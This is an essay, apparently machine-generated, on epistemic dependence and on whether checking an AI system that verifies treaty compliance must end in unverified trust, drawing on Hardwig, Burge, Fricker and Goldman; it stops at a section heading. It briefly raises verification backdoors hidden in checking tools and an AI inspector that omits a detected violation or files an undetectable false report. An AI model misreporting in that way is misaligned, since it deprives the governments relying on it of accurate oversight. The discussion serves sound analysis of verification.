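# Epistemic dependence and whether verifying an advanced AI must end in unverified trust

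## What a chain of verification is and why it seems never to end

Epistemic dependence is believing something because of reasons or evidence that someone else has and the believer does not. A patient who takes a drug on a doctor's advice depends on the doctor, who depends on the people who ran the trials. Much of this dependence involves testimony, which in philosophy means anything that one party puts forward as true and another believes on that party's word. Someone who is uneasy about a piece of testimony can check its source, but they may be just as uneasy about whoever does the checking and the instrument the checker usually needs. A verification chain is a series of checks in which people rely on each check because of a further check on the checker. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether such a chain can end satisfactorily. The question now matters in practice because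 governments are considering how to verify advanced AI systems and how they might use AI to verify one another.

### Two rivals and an AI inspector

Suppose that two rival states have agreed on a limit, such as a cap on nuclear launchers or on the size of the largest AI training run. Neither will admit the other's inspectors, so they consider using an AI system instead. It would read satellite images, power records and computer logs from both sides and tell both governments whether each is keeping to the limit. Before signing, each government has to decide whether to believe that the system reports honestly.

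The example is invented, but real proposals resemble it. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed that the United States and Russia keep to the limits of New START, a nuclear treaty then due to expire in February 2026, and verify compliance from space. Each side would open its silo doors as satellites passed over, and AI would help to detect, classify and count bombers in the images. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that would ban AI training runs above a set size unless the state declared them and accepted monitoring. His main worry is that inspectors with enough access to confirm compliance could also learn secrets, such as how fast a state can mobilise its computing power. That makes it attractive to use a machine that takes in the sensitive data and gives out only a verdict.

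Using a shared machine would also depart from custom. Uppsala University (2026) found in a dataset of agreements that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. A state that sends its own inspectors at least knows who they are. Neither state would have that assurance with a shared machine, so each would have to ask why it should believe what the machine reports.

The obvious reason to trust the system is that it did well in tests. Its developers gave it several thousand past cases with known answers, some of them staged violations, and it reported nearly all of them correctly. Those results are only as reliable as the tests. The test designers may have overlooked the kind of concealment that a determined government would use, or left it out on purpose. Even if a joint panel vouches for the designers, a bug or a planted change in the software that ran the tests and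 recorded the scores could produce a pass whatever the system did. Engineers from both states could read that software line by line, but if a chip it ran on departs from its published design, the chip can alter a result and leave no trace in the code. The two governments could then send inspectors to the chip factory, but the people who trained and pay those inspectors, and the people who built their microscopes, would need checking too.

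Researchers on AI agreements have run into several of these links. The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the authenticity of test results one of its three policy goals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) argue more generally that trusted agreements will probably depend on verifiability all the way down the technical and procedural "stack of dependencies". They also warn that a rival who helps build the checking tools could hide a "verification backdoor" in them and so feign compliance. They propose developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. This may well work better than secrecy, but it adds a link to the chain, because the two states then depend on other people to look for flaws and report them.

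*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows two roles from computer security. A "Prover" tries to show that it has complied, and a "Verifier" tries to establish whether it has. In the example, the AI system is the Verifier, but it also becomes a Prover because someone now has to establish whether it is honest.

The two governments will eventually stop checking, and the person, institution, instrument or assumption at which they stop is the end point of the chain. The trust they place in it without further checks is terminal trust. They may stop at different places. According to a forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides could trust, although each was content with its own domestic chips. A forum post is weak evidence for a claim about diplomatic history, but the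 claim is plausible because each side had good reason to reject the end point that satisfied the other.

### Agrippa's trilemma

The same problem arises when people check each other's claims. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) describe a neighbour who knocks on the door and says that a poisonous snake has escaped and may be in the house. The neighbour learned this from a police text message. The householder, wanting a reason to believe the police, telephones their chief, who heard it from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Atkinson and Peijnenburg admit that anyone who behaved like this would be a little odd, but their point is that, in principle, a reason seems to be good only if another good reason backs it, and that one needs backing too.

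The calls could also lead back to where they began. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer relies on Bill to confirm that Alice told the truth, and on Carly to confirm that Bill usually tells the truth. To check Carly, the hearer must either go back to Alice or Bill, which makes a circle, or find a fourth person, Donald, who must then be checked too.

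The classic statement of the difficulty is in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a physician and philosopher who probably lived in the second century AD. He recorded five "modes", or patterns of argument, with which sceptics brought a disputant to suspend judgement. Tradition credits them to an earlier sceptic called Agrippa, about whom almost nothing is known. Three of the modes together make up what philosophers now call Agrippa's trilemma. Anyone who gives a reason for a claim, and then a reason for that reason, must do one of these things:

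- go on for ever, and so never reach a starting point;
- stop at something assumed without proof;
- go in a circle, using the claim in question to support its own support.

Sextus thought each of them fatal, and his arguments against stopping are the most relevant to the two states. If a disputant may assume something without proof, an opponent has an equal right to assume the opposite. One government can declare that the chip factory is sound and the other can declare that it is not, but neither declaration advances the argument. Sextus adds that if the assumption is true, the disputant makes it suspect by assuming it instead of proving it, and if it is false, everything built on it is unsound. And if assuming things is acceptable, the disputant could just as well assume the disputed conclusion itself. His example of a circle is using the senses to justify the intellect and the intellect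 to justify the senses. Engineers who test a chip with a program that runs on that same chip are in much the same position.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg frame the case against stopping as a dilemma. Either there is a reason to stop at one particular link, in which case the chain has not really stopped, or there is no such reason and the choice of link is arbitrary.

Most philosophers who study knowledge have not given up at this point, and each of the main theories is based on one of the three options. Foundationalism is the theory that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, so a chain may properly stop at them. Infinitism is the theory that reasons may justify a belief even though the chain of them is endless and never repeats. Coherentism is the theory that justification belongs to a whole system of beliefs that support one another, so support need not run in a line.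 Foundationalism is by far the oldest of the three. It goes back to Aristotle, who held that the starting point of a proof cannot itself be proved. Infinitism had no serious defenders until around 2000.

The ancient sceptics suspended judgement about what was true and went on acting by appearances, custom and natural inclination. On their view, the householder should take the neighbour's word and look under the bed. This is sensible advice for the householder, but it helps the two governments less. Rivals may have no shared custom to rely on, and a government that suspends judgement about the AI system must still either sign the agreement or refuse.

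### In principle, in practice, and reasonably

The claim that verification "must end in trust" can mean different things, which people often confuse. It may mean that no chain of checks, however long or well funded, could avoid ending in trust, even in principle. Or it may mean that people cannot avoid ending in trust in practice, because they run out of time, money or access. Neither claim settles whether such trust can be reasonable.

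The practical claim can be true even if the claim of principle is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one objection to the demand that people confirm the general reliability of testimony for themselves, which is that nobody has the time or resources to check the vast number of facts in history, medicine, biology and other fields that this would require. That would hold even if the checking had a natural end. Arms control provides an example of a practical limit. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington was asking for seven. The inspections mattered because seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not results from seismology,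 and the treaty that the powers signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Both governments were prepared to stop checking long before they reached any philosophical regress, but they disagreed about where to stop.

The claim of principle also does not show that terminal trust is unreasonable. Terminal trust lacks a further check, but it can still rest on reasons to think that the trusted party is competent and honest, which blind trust lacks. Suppose a government knows that a chip maker sells to both rivals and would lose its business if anyone found a planted flaw. Nobody has inspected the factory, so a chain that stops there ends in terminal trust, but the government does have a reason to think that the maker is honest. A sceptic can fairly ask what supports that reason, but that question is about what makes trust reasonable, and the fact that the chain ends does not answer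 it. Even if infinitists are right that chains of reasons need not end in principle, two governments with a deadline still have to decide where to stop.

### What it is to trust an end point

Some philosophers would say that nobody can trust a chip. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the starting point for most of the modern discussion, distinguishes trusting from merely relying. For Baier, relying on people means counting on what they will do, whatever their motive, while trusting them means counting on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, whereas people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may have no choice but to go on relying on the shop. They may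 count on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards, which is reliance without trust.

Dormandy (2020), in her *Introduction* to a volume on trust and knowledge, explains the difference through two kinds of expectation. If it is a woman's turn to wash the dishes but her partner usually does it, she may expect *that* he will wash them without expecting it *of* him. Most philosophers think that trust involves expecting something *of* someone. Baier's emphasis on good will is less widely accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives two counterexamples: people trust strangers without presuming their good will, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim.

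If Baier is right, trust in her sense is of little use to the rivals. She allowed that enemies trust each other over a white flag, but a government would be foolish to stake its security on a rival's good will. And an AI system may have no good will to count on. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) concludes that medical AI systems have no motive to act in a patient's interest, and so are not proper objects of the trust that people place in a doctor.

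Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can also have a form of trust in objects. A climber who trusts a rope relies on it and has stopped thinking about whether it is reliable. Walkers trust the ground in the same way until an earthquake. Nguyen offers this as an addition to accounts like Baier's, and it describes an end point rather well, since that is where the questioning stops. Whether the end point is called trust or reliance makes little difference to the regress, because a government that merely relies on a bad chip is as exposed as one that trusts it. The distinction does matter for the kind of reason that could support stopping, which may be good will between friends but will more often be fear of discovery, self-interest, or knowledge of how a device works between rivals.

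According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting someone to do a job involves relying on them to be both competent and willing to do it. For a source of information, being willing means being honest. An AI system is honest, in this sense, if its reports match what it has worked out, whether or not it has anything like motives. An honest AI inspector might still mistake a decoy for a warhead, and a competent one might spot a violation and leave it out of its report. Evidence of competence is therefore not evidence of honesty. If anything, a system that reads satellite images very well is better placed to produce a false report that nobody can detect. A chip can be defective, but only the people who designed and made it can intend the defect, so the question of honesty applies to them.

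### Six views

The views that bear on the two governments' problem disagree mostly about whether the chain can end well and what it would have to end in. On one view, which owes much to the philosopher John Hardwig, nobody can avoid depending on others, because even experts base their conclusions on evidence that only their colleagues have. Reductionists about testimony accept this dependence but require evidence, beyond anyone's say-so, that the trusted party is reliable. Others think people are entitled to accept some assumptions without evidence as long as nothing counts against them, and Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, even places a basic kind of trust before the ability to form justified beliefs. Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that a chain needs no secure first link, because when each link lends only probability to the next, the first link's influence generally fades as the chain grows.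 Advocates of mechanical checking want proofs and cryptography to replace most of the trust now needed, leaving only a small trusted base, which consists of the parts that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold but that the guarantees don't cover. The most pessimistic view is that no method now available can certify an advanced AI as honest, wherever the two governments agree to stop checking.

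## The view that dependence on others cannot be escaped

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, opens by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it makes sense only to people with long training. Hardwig argues that this does not make the beliefs irrational. If he is right, neither the two governments nor anyone else could ever have checked everything for themselves.

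### Good reasons without evidence

The argument concerns two people, A and B, and a proposition p. A has evidence for p, by which Hardwig means roughly anything that counts towards establishing that p is true. B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to think that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. This gives B good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, and Hardwig concludes that B then has good reasons to believe p as well. A need not be an expert. A driver has reason to believe a service station attendant who has checked the oil and says it is fine.

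Hardwig is more interested in cases where B could not have looked. B may lack the competence to do the inquiry and the talent to acquire it. B may be unable to judge whether A's evidence is any good, or even to understand it. Hardwig says he is in this position with relativity, because he did so badly in first-year calculus that he doubts he could ever possess the evidence for it. He still thinks his belief in relativity is rational. In any complex culture, people together know far more than one person could find out alone, so if believing without evidence were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Hardwig thinks no theory of knowledge should have that consequence.

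Hardwig adds the odd claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p. He points out that the case for p is no stronger after B hears of A's evidence than it was before. And if another expert, C, has evidence against p, only A's evidence counts against C's, because B has nothing to add. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this and proposes that B's reason for thinking that A has good reasons is itself evidence for p. Almassi seems to be right. Hearing about A's findings gives B more reason to believe p, even though the total evidence in the world has not grown. Hardwig has a fallback, which he says is enough for most of his conclusions: whatever B's reasons are called, they depend on A's. If A made the findings up, B's belief has no support, however carefully B chose A.

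### Checking experts by asking experts

People can become independent of some experts, and can choose which, so B might be able to learn enough to assess what A says. But Hardwig argues that anyone who tried to become independent of all experts would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". He traces the ideal of intellectual independence to Kant's maxim that people should think for themselves, and calls it romantic.

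B could instead ask other experts about A's standing. A patient can ask several doctors about the local cardiologists, and someone who wants to know how mass media affect voters can ask a political science department who has done the best work. B then relies on the opinion of a third person, C, and needs good reasons to think that C can tell whether A's belief in p is well founded. This is often worth doing, but Hardwig says that when he does so, he has "only extended and refined this reliance". The two governments would also be extending their reliance if they asked a joint panel to vouch for the people who designed the AI system's tests.

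Laypeople also cannot win an argument with an expert on the merits. They can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether those objections are good. When experts disagree among themselves, Hardwig thinks that a layperson who cannot rank them should suspend belief or admit to choosing on non-rational grounds. Laypeople can still question the expert's honesty, since they may have reason to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig observes that such charges matter less between peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and find the fault. That safeguard works only while the expert has peers. If an AI system reads satellite images better than any human analyst, no analyst can find its faults this way, and the governments can only ask what a layperson would ask, such as who built it and what they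 wanted.

### The physics collaboration

Experts depend on one another in the same way, and Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. They had measured how often a beam of light produced short-lived charmed particles. One author, William Bugg, explained to Hardwig how such an experiment is done. Making the equipment and improving the Stanford Linear Accelerator took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team split into five regional groups, looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 charm events. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing its third of the data.

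Bugg told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the work. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a particular number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory, as the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Even a physicist who lived long enough to do everything alone would have gained nothing, since Bugg expected another team to find a considerably better technique within three years.

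Hardwig admits that this is an extreme case, but it was not an isolated one. In three months of 1983, the same journal published 42 articles on particles and fields, of which five had more than 40 authors and only five had a single author. He finds the same dependence in ordinary scholarship. Most footnotes that cite other work are appeals to authority, and scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong.

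He reduces the pattern to a network of five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true then so is o.
- D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that if n and o are true then so is p.
- E knows that D knows p.

In a laboratory, A might have measured the energy of the beam and B might have counted the tracks on the film. C calculates something from A's figure, D combines the result with B's count to conclude that p, and E reads D's paper. None of them has all the evidence for p. Hardwig thinks it would be absurd to say that p is unknown, because most modern science would then be unknown too. He leaves the reader to decide whether D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence, or whether the five know it as a community and none of them can say "I know".

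### When no human has the evidence

Hardwig says that a chain of authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the necessary evidence, because nobody can establish that a claim is true by finding out what other people believe. This gives him an answer to Agrippa's trilemma, at least for testimony, because the appeals to other people stop at someone who has examined the evidence. In the network of five, only A and B have done so, and they hold different parts of it.

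A chain can fail this condition through no fault of B's. Hardwig grants that B may have good reasons to believe p even when p is false or A has no good reasons to believe it. A patient deceived by a skilful impostor may be perfectly rational, but cannot tell from the consulting room that nobody at the end of the chain has good reasons for the belief.

Suppose the AI system has gone through a year of images, power records and logs, and reports that both states kept to the limit. If it had reported a violation at a particular building, analysts could have looked at the picture, and the chain of dependence would have ended with people who had seen the evidence. A report that nothing is wrong rests on the whole body of data. Analysts might be able to check all of it by dividing it up, as the physicists did with their two million pictures. But if the system relies on patterns that no analyst can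 recognise, adding analysts will not help, and no human or group of humans has the evidence.

The chain could be rescued by letting it end with the system, if the system counts as an expert in Hardwig's sense. Such an expert must have carried out sustained and relevant inquiry, which a machine might be said to do, and must also have reasons for believing the result. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that large language models have any internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. If that is right, the system has no reasons for believing what it reports.

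Another way is to treat the system as an instrument, like the physicists' detector, and let the chain end with the people who tested it. They would have evidence that the system is usually right, and if Almassi is correct, that would also be evidence for p. But nobody would have the direct case for p. The physicists were partly in this position, since they ran their measurements through computers. If Hardwig's condition requires the direct case, nobody knows that the two states complied, and a government that signs is relying on good evidence that falls short of knowledge.

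Treating the system as an instrument suits the governments better, because they need not decide whether a machine has beliefs. But the question of honesty remains, because the system can give a misleading summary, whereas a thermometer can only be wrong. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI systems as informants on matters of fact, which is not how they treat thermometers and database queries. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, reports a compromise from the philosopher Freiman, who places AI testimony somewhere between human speech and the output of a device. The inspector seems to belong there, because people test it as they would a device, but it reports in sentences and could leave something out.

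### Partly blind trust

Hardwig went further in a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). In *Experts* (2001), Goldman quotes Hardwig's claim there that trust must be "at least partially blind", and notes that Hardwig soon drops the qualifier and calls knowledge that rests on trust blind. Goldman takes this view to imply that laypeople are never rationally justified in trusting an expert. He himself thinks that laypeople can gather evidence about experts.

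In Hardwig's 1985 paper, B's trust in A is only partly blind, because B cannot see or cannot judge A's evidence but does have reasons to think that A has done the work. However, B usually gets those reasons from other people. B may trust A because of what C said, and may have some reason to trust C, but sooner or later B takes somebody's word without a further reason. Hardwig does not explain in that paper what makes this acceptable.

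### A default right to believe

Some philosophers, called non-reductionists, answer that people need no reason to start believing one another. They hold that people have a presumptive right to believe what others tell them, which lapses if a defeater appears, meaning information that removes or weakens the reason for believing. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane, Washington. The hearer has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy, and non-reductionists say that the hearer may believe her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardwig as a non-reductionist, although his 1985 formula also requires B to have good reasons to believe something about A.

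The view goes back at least to Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who compared testimony with perception. People may trust their eyes without first proving that eyes are reliable, and Reid thought a similar justification applies to trusting testimony. He held that God or nature has given human beings a disposition to tell the truth, a disposition to believe what they hear, and some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. C. A. J. Coady's 1992 argument relies more on the problems with requiring proof. If people needed their own proof that testimony is reliable, they would rarely if ever be justified in believing anyone, because checking Alice's word through Bill means trusting Bill, checking Bill's through Carly means trusting Carly, and nobody has time to confirm enough facts in person.

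Tyler Burge's version (1993) is the most ambitious. Under his Acceptance Principle, people are entitled to accept what someone presents to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. He thinks the principle follows from the nature of reason, not from experience of how often speakers are right. Graham sets out the steps. A source needs beliefs and intentions to produce meaningful statements, and must use reasons in forming them, so an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source. A rational source perceives, remembers and corrects its mistakes, so its beliefs tend to be true. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, although either inference can fail in a particular case.

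Rational people lie when it benefits them, and Burge saw that this leaves an obvious gap in the argument. He replied that reason has the function of presenting the truth, whatever the speaker's interests. A liar may be acting rationally on balance but is still working against that function. A hearer who sees no sign that the speaker has special interests may presume that the speaker is not lying.

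Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but doubts this defence of it. A thing can have a function that it seldom fulfils. A rabbit's danger detector may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep the rabbit alive, and very few sperm fertilise an egg. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth to others, it does not follow that rational beings do so reliably. Graham also doubts that reason's function of supporting truth amounts to a function of passing truth on to other people. And much of what people tell each other comes from perception, which by 2003 Burge himself no longer regarded as inherently reliable. These doubts are good ones, but the principle may still be true because of contingent facts about how human beings live together.

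Richard Foley argues from self-trust to trust in others. Nobody can show that their own faculties are reliable without using those faculties, a problem called epistemic circularity, yet nearly everyone trusts them. Other people have much the same faculties, so Foley argues that anyone who trusts their own is rationally compelled to give some initial trust to other people's, even with no special information about the person speaking. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, accepts the circularity but rejects the inference. She thinks the best defence of self-trust is that people cannot form any beliefs without it, so it cannot be forbidden. That defence does not extend to trusting a particular stranger, which people can usually decline to do. In her account, people use their own faculties to build up a picture of the world, find that some of those around them are reliable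 on some subjects, and trust them for that reason. Goldman adds that Foley's presumption seems to rest on evidence that other people are similar to oneself, so it is unclear in what sense the right to trust them is fundamental.

### The gullibility objection

The most serious objection to a default right is that it would license gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In Jennifer Lackey's example, someone walking home sees a group of aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, in which they seem to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The walker has no reason either to doubt or to believe the report. A default right would permit the walker to believe it, which the critics consider plainly irrational.

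Defenders reply that the right lapses when a defeater appears. Goldman, who takes no side on whether the right exists, gives the example of a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to somebody describe the make and colour of each passing car. He may well be justified in believing the descriptions until he opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road. Some defenders also require hearers to stay alert for defeaters.

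The reply handles the blogger case fairly well, since most adults know that anonymous people on the internet make things up. But they know this from experience, and once that experience counts, evidence about sources provides most of the justification that the default right was meant to provide. The reply does not handle the notebook case, because the walker has no experience of alien writing. A defender could say that the strangeness of the source is itself a defeater, but that comes close to requiring a positive reason for trust after all.

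A defeater also protects only those who come across it. Graham explains that on Burge's account, a hearer remains entitled to believe a habitual liar as long as nothing gives the liar away. That may be the right verdict on the hearer, who has done nothing wrong, but such an entitlement gives a government little protection against a competent deceiver, who takes care to leave no defeaters.

### Whether the right covers an AI's statements

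Of these accounts, Burge's applies most readily to machines. Graham stresses that it covers any rational source, even a Martian or an "intelligent blob". An AI system's report is intelligible, so on the face of it people are entitled to believe it. In 1998 Burge defended accepting the output of the computer program that completed the proof of the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any map. But the mathematicians who wrote that program understood the reasoning it carried out, whereas nobody has a comparable understanding of how a large language model arrives at a sentence.

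Fluent language models also cast doubt on the inference from an intelligible statement to a rational source. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues that these models produce intelligible statements without having beliefs. If this is right, the inference fails for them. The paper's denial may be too sweeping, since a model that finds and corrects an error in its own working does something that at least resembles revising a belief. Still, Burge's principle applies only when there are no stronger reasons for doubt, and the open dispute over whether language models reason at all is plausibly such a reason.

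On Burge's account, the entitlement holds only if taking people at their word is reliable in normal conditions, which Graham interprets as the conditions in which humans evolved language and learned to speak. Machines played no part in those conditions, though this may change for children who grow up talking to them. A hearer may presume that conditions are normal only while nothing suggests otherwise, so a government that knows it is reading a machine's report cannot presume this.

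The other accounts give less reason to trust an AI system. Reid relied on a natural disposition to tell the truth, but an AI system's dispositions depend on its training, and someone has to find out what they are. He also relied on people's sense of when to distrust a speaker, which they developed by dealing with other people. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Foley's argument requires the speaker's faculties to resemble the hearer's, and the fact that an AI system writes sentences like a person's is poor evidence that its faculties are similar. Coady's argument is also much weaker for AI systems. Nobody can check most of what people say, but testers can ask an AI system thousands of questions to which they already know the answers, so they have less excuse for starting with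 trust.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes two things that philosophers expect of a trustworthy speaker, competence and responsiveness to the audience's needs, and turns them into conditions that an AI system must meet before professionals may rely on its output. This approach is sensible and avoids the question of machine belief, but it gives up the default right to trust, since someone must have grounds for thinking that the system meets the conditions.

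Even if the default right to believe testimony covers machines, it may not be enough for the two governments. Each knows that its rival would gain a great deal by tampering with the system and may have had the chance, so each has a defeater, a reason to doubt the system's reports, before the first one arrives. If a government's own analysts contradict the system, the default right will not settle who is correct, because, as Goldman says of conflicting experts, a hearer cannot be entitled to believe both. Either way, the governments will need evidence about the system and the people who made it.

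## The view that trust must rest on evidence about the trusted

The two governments need evidence about the AI system because each suspects the other. Reductionists think everyone needs such evidence about a speaker, even a friendly one. On their view, a hearer learns from testimony by combining more basic sources of knowledge: perceiving that someone made a statement, remembering how such statements have turned out, and inferring that this one is probably true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists also require that the evidence for a speaker's reliability not ultimately rest on more testimony. If people can meet that requirement, their chains of checks end in things they have observed for themselves.

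### Hume on witnesses

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argued that people believe witnesses only because they have found that the facts usually match what witnesses report. He thought that nobody can perceive a necessary connection between any two things, so every inference from one to the other depends on having found them together before. He saw no reason to make an exception for testimony. According to Hume, experience also teaches people why reports tend to be true: people remember things fairly well, most are inclined to tell the truth, and they feel shame when caught lying.

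Since this trust comes from experience, Hume thought it should vary with experience. He was suspicious of testimony when witnesses contradicted one another, were few or of doubtful character, had an interest in what they affirmed, or spoke too hesitantly or too vehemently. He wanted witnesses with a reputation to lose, reporting events so public that someone was bound to expose a lie, before he would be fully assured.

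On Hume's account, the governments need not decide whether an AI system is an informant or an instrument, because all that counts is whether its reports have matched the facts. In her talk *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023), Fricker argued that ChatGPT's output is fake testimony. A follower of Hume could agree and still believe ChatGPT on subjects where it had usually been right.

But Hume's explanation of why witnesses tell the truth is harder to apply to an AI system, which may feel no shame at being caught in a falsehood. If so, we lack one of the usual reasons to expect its true reports to continue. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong, since a machine's long record of correct readings gives some reason to believe the next one, regardless of who accepts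 responsibility for it. Still, Hume's explanation would partly apply if someone would suffer for a false report.

Coady raises the main objection to Hume, which is that nobody has made enough first-hand observations to support the induction. Goldman replies that people may have gathered the evidence in early childhood. Small children mostly hear adults talk about things in plain view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. The child sees the cat and sees that the speaker is looking at it. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen has proposed that the mind has a special mechanism for detecting where other people are looking. A child could therefore conclude, without taking anyone's word for it, that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know.

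Goldman does not press this suggestion hard. He notes that babies may have to assume that adults are talking about what they can see to work out what the words mean. If so, they never discovered it from experience. The reply is also limited, because a child who finds that adults are right about cats has learned little about whether they are right about cardiology. And since adults have little reason to lie about a cat that the child can see, being right about it is better evidence of their competence than of their honesty.

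### Fricker on the speaker at hand

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Fricker accepts that nobody can show from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, because children have to trust people to acquire a language and a picture of the world. But she thinks a hearer needs evidence only that this speaker is trustworthy about this subject on this occasion, and can get it by watching for signs of incompetence or insincerity. This is local reductionism, whereas a global reductionist wants evidence about testimony as a whole. The local version also fits the fact that reliability varies by subject, since most people are right about which music they like but much less reliable about politics.

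Fricker calls the default right to believe "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She argues that anyone who has mastered a language knows too much about how assertions can go wrong to want to believe them by default.

In her view, the hearer's evidence must show that the speaker is trustworthy. As a first approximation, a speaker S is trustworthy about a claim p if p would be true were S to assert it on this occasion. The weaker condition that S does not in fact assert p unless p is true is not enough, because anyone who already knows p can see that it holds without knowing anything about S. Evidence of trustworthiness has to concern S's own character, abilities and circumstances.

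Suppose a government already knows from a spy that its rival is complying, and the AI system then reports compliance. The report is correct, but the government has learned almost nothing about whether the system would have reported a violation. Fricker allows, however, that a track record of many independently confirmed reports can give a reason to trust a speaker more generally.

Critics object that local reductionism asks too much. Three-year-olds have not checked enough of what their parents say to meet its requirement, yet they seem to learn from them. Fricker later exempted young children from the requirement. A traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel also seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Some reductionists reply that the traveller has evidence from the context, which seems right, since a passer-by rarely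 gains anything by misdirecting a tourist.

A more damaging objection comes from psychology. *Deception detection research* describes a popular theory that lying arouses emotions and that hearers catch liars by noticing visible signs of them. Several philosophers of testimony have relied on something like it. But Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) concludes from the experiments that people who monitor speakers are no more reliable than people who trust them blindly. This counts heavily against watching a speaker's face, but less against asking what speakers know and what they would gain by lying, which people outside a laboratory can often find out.

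An AI system's manner is an even worse guide to whether it can be trusted. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* cites studies in which users treated fluent, confident writing as a sign of credibility whether or not it was accurate. When researchers asked language models to state their confidence, the answers clustered near certainty regardless of the models' accuracy. A government that wants evidence about the system will need a source other than its manner.

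### Choosing between two experts

Goldman's 2001 paper is the standard account of where else to look for evidence. It takes up Plato's question in the *Charmides* of whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and the skill to find true answers to new questions about it. A reputation for expertise is not enough.

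He supposes that two apparent experts disagree and a novice has to decide which to believe. A scientist can judge another scientist partly by comparing the other's answers with her own, but the novice has no opinions on the subject that are worth using for this. Jurors are in a similar position when two eyewitnesses contradict each other. They did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman looks for comparable evidence about intellectual experts and finds five sources of it:

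- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the two experts by other experts, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* for novices if they cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, and *exoteric* if they can. Experts' arguments, he says, consist largely of esoteric statements, and novices are also poor judges of whether the evidence supports the conclusion. So novices can seldom get what he calls direct argumentative justification, which is being justified in believing a conclusion because they are justified in believing the premises and that the premises support it.

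Novices may still get indirect argumentative justification by inferring who knows more from how the experts argue. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence the other produces, while the other never answers at all. The novice cannot tell whether the answers are good, but the best explanation for the difference may be that the first expert knows more. Goldman thinks Hardwig gave this possibility too little attention. He also calls using it "a very delicate matter", since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

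Agreement from other experts adds weight only if they reached their views at least partly independently. A thousand disciples who repeat a guru's view add no evidence for it. Credentials are also a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. Credentials therefore can't show whether a whole profession is mistaken. Goldman cites a book in which Robyn Dawes argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

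Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gives a reader good reason to check who funded a report, though it does not prove that anyone lied, since companies may have chosen to sponsor research on their more promising drugs.

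### Claims that anyone can later check

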